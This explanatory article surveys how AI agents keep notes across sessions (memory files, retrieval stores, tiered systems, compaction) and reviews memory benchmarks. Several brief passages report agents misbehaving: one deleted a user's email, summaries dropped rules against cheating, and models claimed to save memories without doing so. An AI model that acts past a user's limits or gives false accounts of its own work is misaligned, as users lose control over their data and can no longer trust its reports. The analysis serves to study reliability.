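# External memory for AI agents: can written notes stand in for memory?

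## Why do AI agents need notes, and what must a note do?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can search a mailbox, edit files or run programs over many steps without a person directing each one. The model carries nothing over from one run to the next, so agents depend on notes, which are text that the agent, its user or the surrounding software saves and later gives back to the model. Notes hold project conventions, records of unfinished work and users' preferences. They also hold instructions about what the agent must not do, and losing or misreading one of these instructions can do real damage.

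### Weights and the context window

A language model draws on information from its weights and its context window. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model absorbed from its training data. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time. Developers normally stop changing the weights when they release a model. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains that a released model can still pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, but that this knowledge disappears before the next conversation. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares the condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

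Even within one conversation, a model appears to remember earlier messages because it rereads them. Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API* describes the programming interface for its Claude models as stateless, meaning that each request has to contain the whole conversation so far. A program can insert earlier "replies" that Claude never produced, and Claude will continue from them. A newer feature, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation so that a program sends only the new messages, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request. The model also builds up temporary internal states while it processes text. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the system typically discards these states at the end of a request, and that they carry nothing across sessions unless software exports them.

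Behrouz and colleagues give the usual reasons for not training each day's experience into a model's weights: retraining is expensive, and repeated small updates tend to damage skills the model already had, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. According to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model can easily recite a fact that training has just added, but it uses that fact less easily. Google Research's *The sleep framework* (October 2026) presents one method for moving knowledge from context into weights, but still describes deployed models as largely static. An ordinary agent therefore works out a difficult request today and starts from zero when the request comes back tomorrow, as Tablan and Taylor describe in *Learning on the Job* (2026). One model also usually serves many users, so its shared weights would be an odd place to store one person's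 rule about one mailbox.

### Scaffolds, sessions and compaction

The scaffold is the software around the model. It assembles the text the model receives, runs the tools the model calls, and stores the notes. A session is one continuous run of an agent. When it ends, the scaffold discards the context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, every session starts with a fresh context window, and the scaffold loads certain memory files into it before the user types anything.

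Long sessions bring the same problem on a smaller scale, because the history outgrows the context window. The scaffold then performs compaction, which *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes. When the context is nearly full, often at 90 to 95% of the limit, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise its work so far, discards the old context and continues from the summary. Bigger windows only postpone this. Several current Claude models accept a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and Anthropic notes that compaction works the same way at that size. The scaffold may well keep the full history in storage, but the agent no longer acts on it, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) stresses. The summary is therefore a kind of note that the model writes for the rest of the session.

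The model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will require. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on very long agent histories, points out that compacting a history loses information, so two different histories can produce the same summary. Suppose one history contains the user's instruction not to delete any email before confirmation, and the other is identical except that it lacks this instruction. If both produce the same summary, an agent that has only the summary cannot tell which history it came from, however intelligent the agent is.

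An agent can forget a great deal without harm. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that agents can complete long tasks without keeping their entire history in the context window. According to Salle and colleagues, this is partly because on many tasks the agent's progress is saved in files, which it can read again. But a rule that the user gave in conversation may not be recorded anywhere else. An agent that returns to a half-cleaned mailbox can see which messages are gone, but not that the user wanted to be asked first.

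### Remembering that and remembering to

Psychologists distinguish retrospective memory, which is recalling past information when asked, from prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right later moment without being asked. For example, answering "where is the cello?" takes retrospective memory, while saying "don't forget the cello" as a friend steps out of the taxi takes prospective memory. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses this example, tests both abilities in language models on identical conversations. It finds that leading models still answer direct questions almost perfectly in conversations long enough that their unprompted reminders have clearly declined.

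A note must also help the agent act at the right time. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share some slides after approval. A later discussion of revisions may remind the agent of the request, but it should not share the slides yet. It should share them when an approval notice arrives, even though nobody has repeated the request.

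### One instruction, four stages

An agent needs both sorts of memory to follow the instruction "Do not delete any email until I confirm." The instruction closely follows an example in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which responds to a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's email. It is a standing constraint, which limits how the agent may pursue its goal (a tidy inbox) without changing the goal, and stays in force until the user revises or withdraws it or its scope ends. Four conditions must hold for a note to carry the constraint from Monday's session to Tuesday's.

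Someone or something has to write the rule down, because on Monday it exists only as a line of chat. The wording of the note matters, since the rule contains a forbidden act, a scope (any email) and a condition that lifts the ban. A note such as "user is careful about deletions" mentions the topic but doesn't state the rule. Bei and colleagues built a system that stores each pending intention as a structured record with a goal, an optional condition for acting on it, a mark for one-off or recurring, and pointers to the messages that support it. The condition field stays empty when the messages supply no condition. Claude Code's automatic notes are looser. The agent saves what it judges would be useful in a future conversation, and Anthropic says it does not save something every session.

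The note must then survive and stay accurate. A summary may drop it, or a later edit may overwrite it. A note can also become wrong because it wasn't changed. If the user writes on Monday evening "go ahead and delete the newsletters", an unaltered note still records a ban that the user has lifted. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve memory systems and found that each layer of summarising or fact extraction discards information, and that systems with no means of retiring old entries return stale facts.

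A note on disk has no effect until the scaffold loads it into the context window. Scaffolds load some notes automatically and leave others for the agent to open or search for. Claude Code, for instance, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to its automatic notes, whichever limit comes first, so a rule on line 230 would be saved but not loaded. Search can also miss a note that is worded differently from the request. Tuesday's request to "tidy up the promotions folder", for example, shares hardly a word with Monday's rule.

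Finally, the agent has to act on the note correctly. Even with the rule in view, it must decide whether a user's "looks good, carry on" counts as confirmation, which deletions that covers, and whether emptying the trash folder counts as deleting. Once the user has confirmed, the agent should delete, and an agent that keeps asking has also misapplied the note. To distinguish a failure at this stage from an earlier loss of the information, Zhang and colleagues ask the model directly about the constraint. If the model can state the constraint but didn't act on it, the information was available and the model failed to use it. Wang and colleagues likewise measure whether a rule survives in the summary separately from whether the model complies with it.

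These stages roughly follow a division that Bei and colleagues take from the psychology of prospective memory: forming an intention, retaining it, initiating it and executing it. The fit is imperfect because initiation happens within one mind in a person, whereas in an agent the scaffold may fetch the note while the model has to recognise when to act on it. Either the scaffold or the model can fail at this stage while the other works.

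### How small losses multiply

Suppose that each stage succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The figures here are illustrative, and no experiment supplied them. The chance that the instruction gets through all four is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81,

so a process that looks sound at every step fails nearly one time in five. To reach 95% overall, each stage would need to succeed about 98.7% of the time.

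The same arithmetic applies within the second stage alone when compaction is repeated. If a rule survives any one summary with probability 0.8, it survives five in a row with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The 0.8 is again invented, but it is plausible. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that a summary kept about 81% of the constraints users had given. The agent must also follow a standing constraint every time it has a chance to break it. If it does so 99% of the time and has a hundred independent chances to delete something, it will avoid any violation only about 37% of the time.

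The weakest assumption in these calculations is that failures at different stages are independent. If the same badly worded notes tend to fail at several stages, the failures overlap, and the overall success rate is higher than the product of the stages' rates. The same researchers found something like this in a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary lacked about 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth lacked about 1.9. If every rule had faced the same independent risk each time, the tenth would have lacked about 2.9. Some models also drop rules far more readily than others, which the average doesn't show. Losses still accumulate, but a single survival rate doesn't reliably predict how many rules a particular agent will lose.

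### Commitment or cue

How well a note must work to stand in for memory depends on whether it serves as a commitment or a cue. A note works as a commitment if the agent acts only when the action is due, and not after the user has cancelled it. The commitment must also persist while the agent is busy with other work, and change only by legitimate revision. A cue only has to make the right action more likely, provided that the model reads and understands it.

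Each clause of the first definition rules out an easy way for an agent to seem reliable. An agent that never deletes anything will always obey the ban, but it fails once the user confirms the deletion, because it still won't delete. An agent that raises every remembered concern at every turn will never miss the right moment, but it will also interrupt when it has no reason to. Zhang and colleagues therefore include cases in which an earlier message has already resolved the problem and the agent should stay silent. They also attach unrelated requests to the message that should prompt action, to test whether the agent still follows the constraint while handling other work.

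Perhaps the least obvious requirement is legitimate revision, which means that a rule should change only when someone with the authority to change it does so. The user may narrow or drop the email rule. A careless summary that omits the rule has the same effect on the agent's behaviour as the user dropping it, but it isn't a legitimate revision. Neither is a message in the inbox that happens to contain the words "deletion confirmed".

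An agent must be reliable on all four counts, but it need not be certain to succeed, since people with firm intentions are not either. How reliable it must be depends on the stakes. It may occasionally forget a formatting preference, but not a ban on irreversible deletion. This test covers only behaviour, and philosophers have required more than that before calling something a commitment.

A cue can still be very valuable. If an agent asks before deleting in 60% of cases without a note and in 90% with one (invented figures again), the note prevents three quarters of the failures, but the user would be unwise to stop checking. Anthropic similarly describes Claude Code's memory files as "context, not enforced configuration", and doesn't guarantee strict compliance. Where an action must not happen, the company recommends a hook, a small program that the scaffold runs at a fixed point whatever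 the model decides. A hook that blocks the delete command would protect the mailbox even if the model never saw the rule. The protection would then come from the hook rather than the note, and the hook would need its own way to register that the user has confirmed.

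## How do scratchpads, memory files and retrieval stores work?

Software for agents keeps notes in four main ways. A scratchpad is working text that an agent writes for its own use within one task. A memory file is a plain-text file that the scaffold or the agent reads in later sessions. A retrieval store is a database of text from which the scaffold fetches the entries that best match a query. A tiered system always keeps a small core of text in the context window and puts everything else in a searchable archive. Many products now mix these designs, so a product's label is less informative than who writes its notes, what form they take, and what brings them back into the context window.

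### Scratchpads and to-do lists

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained language models to write out the intermediate steps of a calculation before the answer, and called this written work a scratchpad. To add two long numbers, a model wrote down each digit and carry in turn. A model rereads its own output as it produces more, so it could store partial results in the written steps instead of working everything out at once. The models improved at long addition and at predicting what short programs would do.

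An agent's scratchpad works the same way. The model writes it, and the scaffold leaves it in the context, where the model sees it at every later step until compaction or the end of the session. The model therefore doesn't depend on a search that could miss it.

A to-do list is a scratchpad with a fixed format. The agent lists its steps, marks each one as pending or done, and rewrites the list as it works, which puts a fresh copy of the unfinished steps near the end of a long context. For the mailbox job, the steps might be to find the newsletters, group them by sender, ask the user, and delete them. The user's rule about confirmation is on the list only because the agent turned it into a step. A standing constraint doesn't work well as a step because it is never finished. Once the agent has marked "ask the user" as done for one batch of email, the list has no pending step to ask about the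 next batch.

The list also disappears with the context. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) recommends keeping open tasks in a project file or an issue tracker instead.

### How notes came to outlast the task

Three projects in 2023 gave agents notes that outlasted a single attempt or context window. In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues simulated a small town of 25 characters, each with a time-stamped list of observations in plain English. Before a character acted, the software scored every entry for recency, importance and relevance to the situation, and put the highest-scoring entries into the prompt. The model also periodically wrote broader conclusions from recent entries, which went into the same list.

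Shinn, Cassano and colleagues built *Reflexion* for agents that attempt a task repeatedly. After a failure, the agent wrote a short account of what went wrong, and the scaffold included it in the next attempt. *MemGPT*, by Packer, Wooders and colleagues, adapted the way operating systems move data between fast memory and disk so that programs can use more memory than the machine has. The model called functions to move text between its context window and outside storage.

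In *Generative Agents*, the software selected what to fetch, while in *MemGPT* the model did. Current products are still split between these two approaches. Huang and colleagues collected 218 papers on agent memory from 2023 to 2025, with growth accelerating sharply in 2025.

### Memory files that people write

Developers can write rules they want Claude Code to follow every day in a file named CLAUDE.md. At launch, Claude Code looks for files with this name in the folder where it starts and in every folder above. It joins the files it finds, from broadest to most specific, and adds them to the context as a user message after the system prompt (the opening instructions it gives the model). No file overrides another, and Anthropic warns that if two instructions conflict, Claude may follow either one.

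Files in lower folders stay out of the context until Claude works on something there. A developer can also attach a rule to a pattern of file names, such as everything in the billing folder, and Claude Code loads the rule when Claude opens or edits a matching file. The same event makes the rule relevant and loads it, which few memory devices manage and which is close to what prospective memory requires. But this only works if a file path shows that the rule is relevant, so it can't load a rule about messages to board members when Claude writes one.

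These on-demand files also have a size limit. With a context window of 200,000 tokens, Claude receives the first 40,000 characters of a file and a note to read the rest. The remaining instructions stay out of context unless Claude reads them.

CLAUDE.md is specific to one company's product, but OpenAI released AGENTS.md in August 2025 as a shared format for the same purpose. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted it by that December, when a new Linux Foundation body took it over.

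OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains how Codex, the company's programming agent, reads these files. Once per run, Codex takes one file from the user's Codex settings folder, then at most one from each folder on the path from the project's top folder down to the current one. It joins them in that order, and where instructions differ, the later ones take precedence. Codex stops adding files when the total reaches 32 KiB, roughly 32,000 characters of English, so when the files exceed that limit, it leaves out those closest to the current folder, which would have taken precedence.

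Two other loading rules can remove an instruction by accident. In Codex, a file named AGENTS.override.md replaces the ordinary AGENTS.md in its folder, so anyone who writes one to change a single setting has to copy the other rules across. Claude Code reads AGENTS.md by default only when it finds no CLAUDE.md or private CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or above it. As Soldani points out, a developer who adds a CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md silently stops Claude Code from reading the shared file. Someone could add a note about preferred formatting and lose the team's ban on touching the live database.

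### Memory files that agents write

Claude also writes its own notes in Claude Code, through a feature Anthropic calls auto memory. It saves facts about the user, corrections the user has made, the state of ongoing work, and pointers to information elsewhere. It is supposed to skip anything it could work out from the code. Each memory gets its own topic file, and a file named MEMORY.md indexes them.

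The scaffold loads the index at the start of a session, up to a limit, but not the topic files. Claude opens those when it judges that it needs them. If a user types "remember not to delete any email until I confirm", Claude saves the instruction to auto memory, unless the user asks for it to go in CLAUDE.md. A later session then starts with a line in the index, but the full rule, including the condition that lifts the ban, may be in a topic file that Claude doesn't open. In that case, whether Claude follows the rule depends largely on how it worded the line in the index.

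After each write, Claude Code checks the length of the index. If the index is too long, the write still succeeds, but Claude Code returns an error with an instruction to shorten it. To shorten it, Claude merges entries or drops those it considers stale. Soldani notes that nothing reviews an entry before Claude uses it, and advises developers to keep decisions, deadlines and policies in files that people review.

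Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a more basic system for developers who build their own agents on Claude. Claude requests an operation on a directory called /memories (view, create, edit, rename or delete), and the developer's application carries it out and returns the result. Anthropic's interface automatically adds an instruction to check this directory before doing anything else, with a warning that Claude's context might be reset at any moment.

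In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help with a customer's support ticket. Claude lists the directory and finds two files, one for customer service guidelines and one for refund policies. It opens the guidelines, reads that it should address customers by first name, and asks the user for the ticket's details. The listing shows only file names and sizes, so Claude has to guess from a file's name whether it is relevant. Claude doesn't open the refund file, so any relevant rule in it would stay out of Claude's context.

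For software projects that take many sessions, Anthropic recommends that the agent create a progress log and a checklist of features in the first session. In every later session, the agent reads both before starting and updates the log before ending. It marks a feature as complete only after testing it from end to end, because it will rely on the log in the next session. Anthropic also suggests periodically deleting memory files that have gone unread for a long time. This is a sensible way to remove old facts, but it could also delete a ban that matters only twice a year, because that file would go unread for long periods too.

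Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, keeps much shorter notes. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* gives a limit of 2,200 characters (about 8 to 15 entries) for MEMORY.md, which holds the agent's notes on its environment and past lessons, and 1,375 characters (about 5 to 10 entries) for USER.md, a profile of the user. The scaffold copies both files into the system prompt at the start of each session, so the agent doesn't have to decide to open them.

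When a file is full, an agent that tries to add an entry gets an error listing the current entries, and it must shorten or remove some of them before adding the new one. The agent therefore has to decide what to discard while it is doing other work, and a ban on deleting email counts toward the same 2,200-character limit as a note about the operating system.

The copy in the system prompt also stays fixed for the whole session. Nous Research does this for speed and cost, because the software running the model can reuse earlier computation when prompts begin with the same text. The agent saves new entries to disk immediately, but they enter the system prompt only in the next session. If the user lifts the email ban mid-session and the agent corrects its file, the system prompt still contains the ban, so the model sees both the ban and the user's withdrawal of it. On messaging services such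 as Telegram, a session can run for weeks unless the user resets it, so the copy can be weeks out of date.

Nous Research reports that the most common complaint is that an agent agrees to remember something but has no record of it in the next session. Usually the model wrote "I'll remember that" without calling the tool that saves a note, which small models often do. Nous Research also removed a command that replaced whole entries, because models had used it to change a single phrase and erased the other facts in the entry.

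### Searching by similarity

A few thousand characters can't hold months of work, and reading every old file would fill the context window. A retrieval store solves this by fetching only a few entries at a time. Most such stores rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. The embeddings come from a separate model trained to give texts with similar meanings lists that point in similar directions.

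When a note arrives, the software computes its embedding and saves it with the text. When a request arrives, the software computes an embedding for that too, compares it with every saved one, and puts the closest few notes into the context. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, n) = (q · n) / (|q| × |n|)

Here q is the embedding of the request and n is the embedding of a note. To get q · n, the software multiplies each number in q by the matching number in n and adds the results. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of q's squared numbers. A score of 1 means q and n point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

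Suppose a user asks an agent to "send the update to Anna". Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three invented ones are enough to show the problem. Let the request be (0.9, 0.1, 0.2). One saved note reads "nothing goes to board members before legal review", with the embedding (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). It scores

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) / (√0.86 × √0.91) = 0.24 / 0.885 ≈ 0.27.

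Another note records some earlier update that has no bearing on today's. Its embedding is (0.8, 0.2, 0.1), and it scores

(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (√0.86 × √0.69) = 0.76 / 0.770 ≈ 0.99.

Anna is on the board. If the software fetches only the best match, the agent receives the useless note and sends the update without legal review. The search works as designed, because the old update resembles the request more closely.

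Fetching more notes would help in a small store, but in a store with forty notes about past updates, the rule could rank below all of them. Searching for matching words is no better, since the request and the rule share only the word "to". They are related because Anna is on the board, but that fact appears in neither text.

An agent could look Anna up first and then search for "send the update to Anna, a board member". If that query had the embedding (0.6, 0.6, 0.3), the rule would score about 0.80 and the old update about 0.84. The rule would still come second, but a search that returns several notes would include it. But the agent would have to guess that Anna's position is relevant before seeing the rule that makes it so.

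### Extracted facts, linked notes and dated graphs

Mem0 is a memory service that sits between an application and its model. The application sends each stretch of conversation to Mem0, where a language model picks out facts worth keeping and the service saves them with their embeddings. Before the next request to the main model, the application searches the store and decides which results to include in the prompt, according to Mem0. The agent doesn't have to do anything, but the notes it receives are another model's wording of what the user said, so a condition or an exception can be lost before the note is saved.

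Mem0's earlier version processed new information in two passes. The first extracted facts, and the second compared them with the saved ones and added, updated or deleted entries. *The token efficient memory algorithm*, from Mem0, reports that updates sometimes erased key information and that deletions sometimes removed facts that would have been useful later. The current version makes a single pass and only adds entries, so when a user moves from New York to San Francisco, it saves the new city alongside the old one.

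With this change, conflicts between notes have to be resolved when the notes are read rather than when they are written. If the user bans deleting email on Monday morning and permits deleting the newsletters that evening, the store can now hold both instructions, and something has to work out on Tuesday which one applies. The earlier version could lose a rule that was still in force, while the current one can return a rule the user has withdrawn. Zhou and colleagues found this second weakness in systems that never retire old entries. Mem0 nonetheless reports large gains on two memory benchmarks from the change.

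A-MEM, a research system from 2025, stores small, linked notes. A language model writes each note with keywords, tags and a line of context. The system finds the existing notes most similar to the new one, and the model chooses which to link to it. The model may also revise the descriptions of older notes to reflect the new one. A search begins with the closest matches and then follows their links. If A-MEM had linked a note that Anna joined the board to the note about legal review, a search for Anna could reach the rule. These revisions add a risk, because the model can change a note's description when nobody has changed the instruction behind it.

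Zep stores facts as a graph, in which people and things are points and each fact is a dated link between two of them, such as "Anna – is a member of – the board". Zhou and colleagues describe it as searching by embeddings, by keyword matching and by following links outwards. From Anna, a search could reach the board in one step and the rule "nothing goes to board members before legal review" in another, if the model that built the graph had recorded both. It is less certain that the model would have recorded the rule, because a prohibition with a condition is harder to express as a link between two points than Anna's membership is.

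When a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep keeps the old one but marks it as no longer valid. A store like this could show that the email ban began on Monday morning and that the user changed it on Monday evening. Of the designs here, this comes closest to recording that an instruction was legitimately revised. A language model still has to judge what the new message changed, though. For example, permission to delete newsletters shouldn't lift the ban on deleting everything else.

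### Tiered systems

Letta, a company that grew out of the MemGPT project, describes the original design in *Agent memory & architecture*. The context window always contains the system instructions, the recent messages and several memory blocks, which are short labelled texts on topics such as the user or the agent's role. The agent can insert text into a block, replace part of it or rewrite the whole block.

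Two stores lie outside the context. Recall memory keeps the full text of the conversation history, so the agent can still search for older messages after compaction. Archival memory holds facts that the agent or a developer has saved, and the agent searches it by meaning.

The model sees an email rule in a memory block at every step. If the rule is in archival memory instead, it has no effect until the agent thinks to search for it and finds it. The core has to stay small to leave room for the work, so the agent can't keep everything there. As in compaction, it usually has to choose what to keep before it knows what will matter.

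Letta has since moved its agents to file-based memory. Letta's *MemFS* describes a folder of markdown files for each agent. Files at the top level go into the system prompt on every turn. Lower folders stay out of context, each with its own index, and the agent finds them by folder and file name. Embedding search is not included by default, but users can install it. The design closely resembles Claude Code's auto memory, which also has an index file named MEMORY.md. Hermes Agent divides memory in a similar way, with two small files always in context and a keyword search over every past session.

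Notes in plain files are easy to correct, because a person can open the file and edit it. Letta also keeps each agent's memory in git, the version-control system programmers use for code. Every saved edit stays in the history, so a user who finds a rule missing can see when it disappeared and restore it. Hermes Agent can ask the user to approve each note before saving it, but this setting is off by default. Errors in a retrieval store are harder to spot. A developer can query the database, but a user may learn of a wrong entry only when the agent acts on it.

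| Design | Always visible to the model | Must be opened or searched for | Who can inspect or correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad or to-do list | All of it, until compaction or the end of the session | Nothing | The user, if the scaffold displays it; the agent rewrites it |
| CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md | Files from the working folder and those above it, within size limits | Files in lower folders and, in Claude Code, rules tied to file patterns | Anyone who can edit the project's files |
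| Claude Code's auto memory | The start of the MEMORY.md index | Topic files | The user, in any text editor; Claude |
| Anthropic's memory tool | The instruction to check the directory | Every memory file | The developer whose application stores the files; Claude |
| Hermes Agent | Both small files, as they stood when the session began | Past sessions | The user, who can also require approval of each note; the agent |
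| Mem0 | Nothing | Every extracted fact | The developer, through the service |
| A-MEM | Nothing | Every note, by similarity and then by links | Whoever runs the database; a language model revises older notes |
| Zep | Nothing | Every fact, by similarity, keywords and links | Whoever runs the database, which also keeps outdated facts |
| Letta, original MemGPT design | Memory blocks and recent messages | Older messages and archival memory | The developer; the agent |
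| Letta's MemFS | Top-level files | Files in lower folders | Anyone with access to the agent's git repository, including its history; the agent |

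## How much do notes help an agent recall and use what it has learned?

Notes help an agent most when it couldn't easily find the information again. In 2026 tests, memory systems seemed to help with long customer-service dialogues and web tasks but did little for programming agents, which can reread the code. Systems that kept the original text tended to recall more than those that kept summaries. Nearly all of this evidence concerns retrospective memory, because in the tests the agent either answers a direct question or does a task that calls for the stored information.

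### Questions about old conversations

*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) calls LoCoMo and LongMemEval the two most widely used public tests of long-term conversational memory. In both, a system processes a long chat history and then answers questions about it.

LoCoMo has ten conversations. According to *Hippocampus* (2026), two language models wrote the dialogues from invented personalities and timelines of events, and people then corrected inconsistencies. *AMA* (2026), a paper on another memory system, gives an average of 27 sessions and about 16,600 tokens per conversation. It uses 1,540 questions, of which 841 require a single fact, 282 require several facts, 321 concern time and 96 also draw on general knowledge. The full set has 1,986 questions, but *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) leaves out the adversarial ones, and the other two papers that give a count also use 1,540. We can therefore learn little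 from their scores about how a system handles misleading questions.

A model can also read a whole LoCoMo conversation at once. In *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025), GPT-4o-mini did better this way than with either of two memory systems. It scored 0.723 out of 1 with the full conversation in its context, 0.613 with Mem0 and 0.513 with LangMem.

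LongMemEval is harder to pass by rereading the history, because its standard histories run to about 115,000 tokens. Its 500 questions cover extracting facts, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about time, using updated facts, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. *LongMemEval* (2024) reported a 30% drop in accuracy when commercial assistants and long-context models had to remember information over sustained interactions. On the benchmark's questions about time, compact stores did better than the full history and used far fewer tokens.

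Neither benchmark covers an agent's own work. In *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's history consists largely of machine output such as code, tables and web pages, and that each action affects what can happen next. A summary can safely omit much less from an agent's log than from a chat, where it can drop the small talk.

### Recalling an agent's own work

AMA-Bench tests memory systems on records of agents doing six kinds of task, including web browsing, programming, database queries and games. Annotators with research experience wrote 12 questions for each record, 2,496 in total. The questions test whether a system can recall the order of events, work out which step made another possible, track the current state, and extract key information from repetitive logs. The memory system first processes the whole record, then a language model answers each question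 using what the system retrieves.

Almost every memory system did worse than simply giving the model the whole record. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, answered 51.8% of the questions correctly with the whole record in its context. It scored about 46% with the best existing memory systems, 33% with MemGPT, 32% with A-MEM and 21% with Mem0. A plain embedding search over chunks of the record scored 42%, better than most of the specialised designs. Only AMA-Agent, which Zhao and colleagues built, beat the full record, at 57.22%. Using a stronger model made a bigger difference, with GPT-5.2 scoring 72.26% when it read the whole record.

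On a second set of questions about simulated worlds, accuracy from reading the full record fell sharply once records exceeded 32,000 tokens, while AMA-Agent's accuracy stayed fairly steady up to 128,000.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor results to compression that discards details and to similarity search that misses causal links. Suppose an agent picks up a key at step 12 and opens a cabinet with it at step 60. The question "Why could the agent open the cabinet?" resembles every note about the cabinet, but the answer is in the note about the key. Similarity search can miss the link between an update for Anna and a rule about board members for the same reason.

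AMA-Agent tries to record such links in advance. A language model reads each action with the observations before and after it, and notes which states depend on which others. To answer a question, the system fetches the five closest entries by embedding. If it judges them insufficient, it follows the recorded links or runs a keyword search. It followed links for only 10% of a sample of 200 questions and used keyword search for 23.5%, but its score fell to 43% without the graph of links and to 44% without the extra search tools.

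Another experiment separated losses in writing from losses in searching. In BabyAI, a simulated grid world, the model scored 46% when it received the exact original steps that contained the answer. It scored 37% when it received the versions stored by HippoRAG2, which searches a graph of linked facts, and 21% when HippoRAG2 also had to find them. With MemoryBank, which summarises its entries, the model scored 27% using the stored versions and 26% after search, so most of the loss came from writing. Better search would help HippoRAG2 considerably but could do little for MemoryBank, whose notes no longer contain much of what the model needs.

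However, the scores by question type only partly support the causal explanation. Compared with reading the whole record, plain embedding search lost just 2 percentage points on causal questions, but 13 on the order of events and 14 on the current state. The loss on current state is serious for a standing constraint, because an agent that finds the email ban also needs to know whether the user has lifted it.

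### Searching files or searching a database

Each AMA-Bench question concerns one piece of work, while *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests what a system can learn from many pieces of work. Its 451 questions are about customised websites, including an online shop, a forum and a business-software platform. The smaller version of the test gives the system 100 past runs, or about 25 million tokens, and the larger gives it about 500 runs, or 115 million tokens.

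The questions cover five abilities:

- **Static state recall:** remembering what pages contain and where things are.
- **Dynamic state tracking:** knowing how actions change the site.
- **Workflow knowledge:** knowing the steps for common tasks.
- **Environment gotchas:** recognising recurring problems specific to the site.
- **Premise awareness:** noticing when a question assumes something false about the site.

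The memory system gathers evidence for each question, and the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers from up to 200,000 tokens of it. Without any evidence, the model scores 1.3%.

Wu and colleagues compared retrieval pipelines, which search with embeddings, with coding agents that searched past runs saved as files, and built an improved version of each. The improved pipeline, AgentRunbook-R, keeps raw observations, state changes and written advice in three separate stores. The improved coding agent, AgentRunbook-C, gives OpenAI's Codex a guide to the job, an index of the files and a script for inspecting them.

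| Method | Accuracy with 100 runs | Accuracy with about 500 runs | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search over past steps | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 |
| The same search, plus notes on each run | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2–0.3 |
| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26–27 |
| Codex searching files | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177–186 |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108–140 |

The coding agents that searched files were far more accurate than the retrieval pipelines, but also far slower. Some of their lead in accuracy may come from the model rather than the files, because the agents used GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning effort while the pipelines used Qwen3.5-9B.

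These files also held complete records, so they were very different from a short MEMORY.md. In AgentRunbook-R, removing the raw observations lowered the score by 16 points on the smaller version and 24 on the larger. Removing the written advice lowered it by less than 1 point on the smaller version and 7 on the larger. Notes were a useful addition to the records, especially when there were more records to search, but they couldn't replace them.

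Even when Codex received only the runs that contained the answers, it scored 52% on gotchas, compared with 90% overall. Gotcha questions are the closest in the benchmark to the warnings people put in memory files.

### Which parts of a memory system matter?

Zhou and colleagues found no single best system among the twelve they tested, so they also changed one component at a time. What a system stored mattered a great deal. LightMem can store text in several forms. On LoCoMo, it scored 38.9 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer when it stored users' original messages, and 15.6 when it stored summaries. Removing filler words while keeping the original phrasing barely changed the LoCoMo score, but on LongMemEval it cut the share of responses containing the exact answer from 26.0% to 10.7%.

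More elaborate processing often helped little. A deeper hierarchy of notes in a system called MemTree raised its LoCoMo score by half a point. In SimpleMem, planning a search before running it raised the score from 18.7 to 20.7, but adding a round of reflection lowered it to 20.0. Extracting memories more selectively in MemOS helped slightly on LongMemEval but reduced the LoCoMo score from 40.8 to 5.0. Two of the researchers behind the comparison work at MemTensor and helped write the MemOS paper, so the system's favourable results elsewhere in the comparison should be treated with some caution.

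The strongest case for specialised stores is in updating facts. On LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, Zep's responses contained the correct answer 44.4% of the time, compared with 20.0% for a model reading the long history and 15.6% for Mem0. Zep's dated links seem well suited to tracking such changes. None of these experiments measured how reliably agents correct plain files.

Zep scored above 84 on a combined measure of answer quality, compared with 48.3 for LightMem. But it took about 155 seconds per question, including the time to build the store, compared with 3.7 for LightMem. Even if searching a store is quick, building it can take a long time, which is worthwhile only if the agent will use the store often enough.

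Mem0 sells an external memory layer and claims that agents using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 need one for long-term preferences and plans. But a folder of files is also an external memory layer. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, LightMem was both better and faster than Mem0, which scored 21.4 for quality and took 35.9 seconds per question. However, they tested a version of Mem0 that updated and deleted memories, and the company has since replaced that design.

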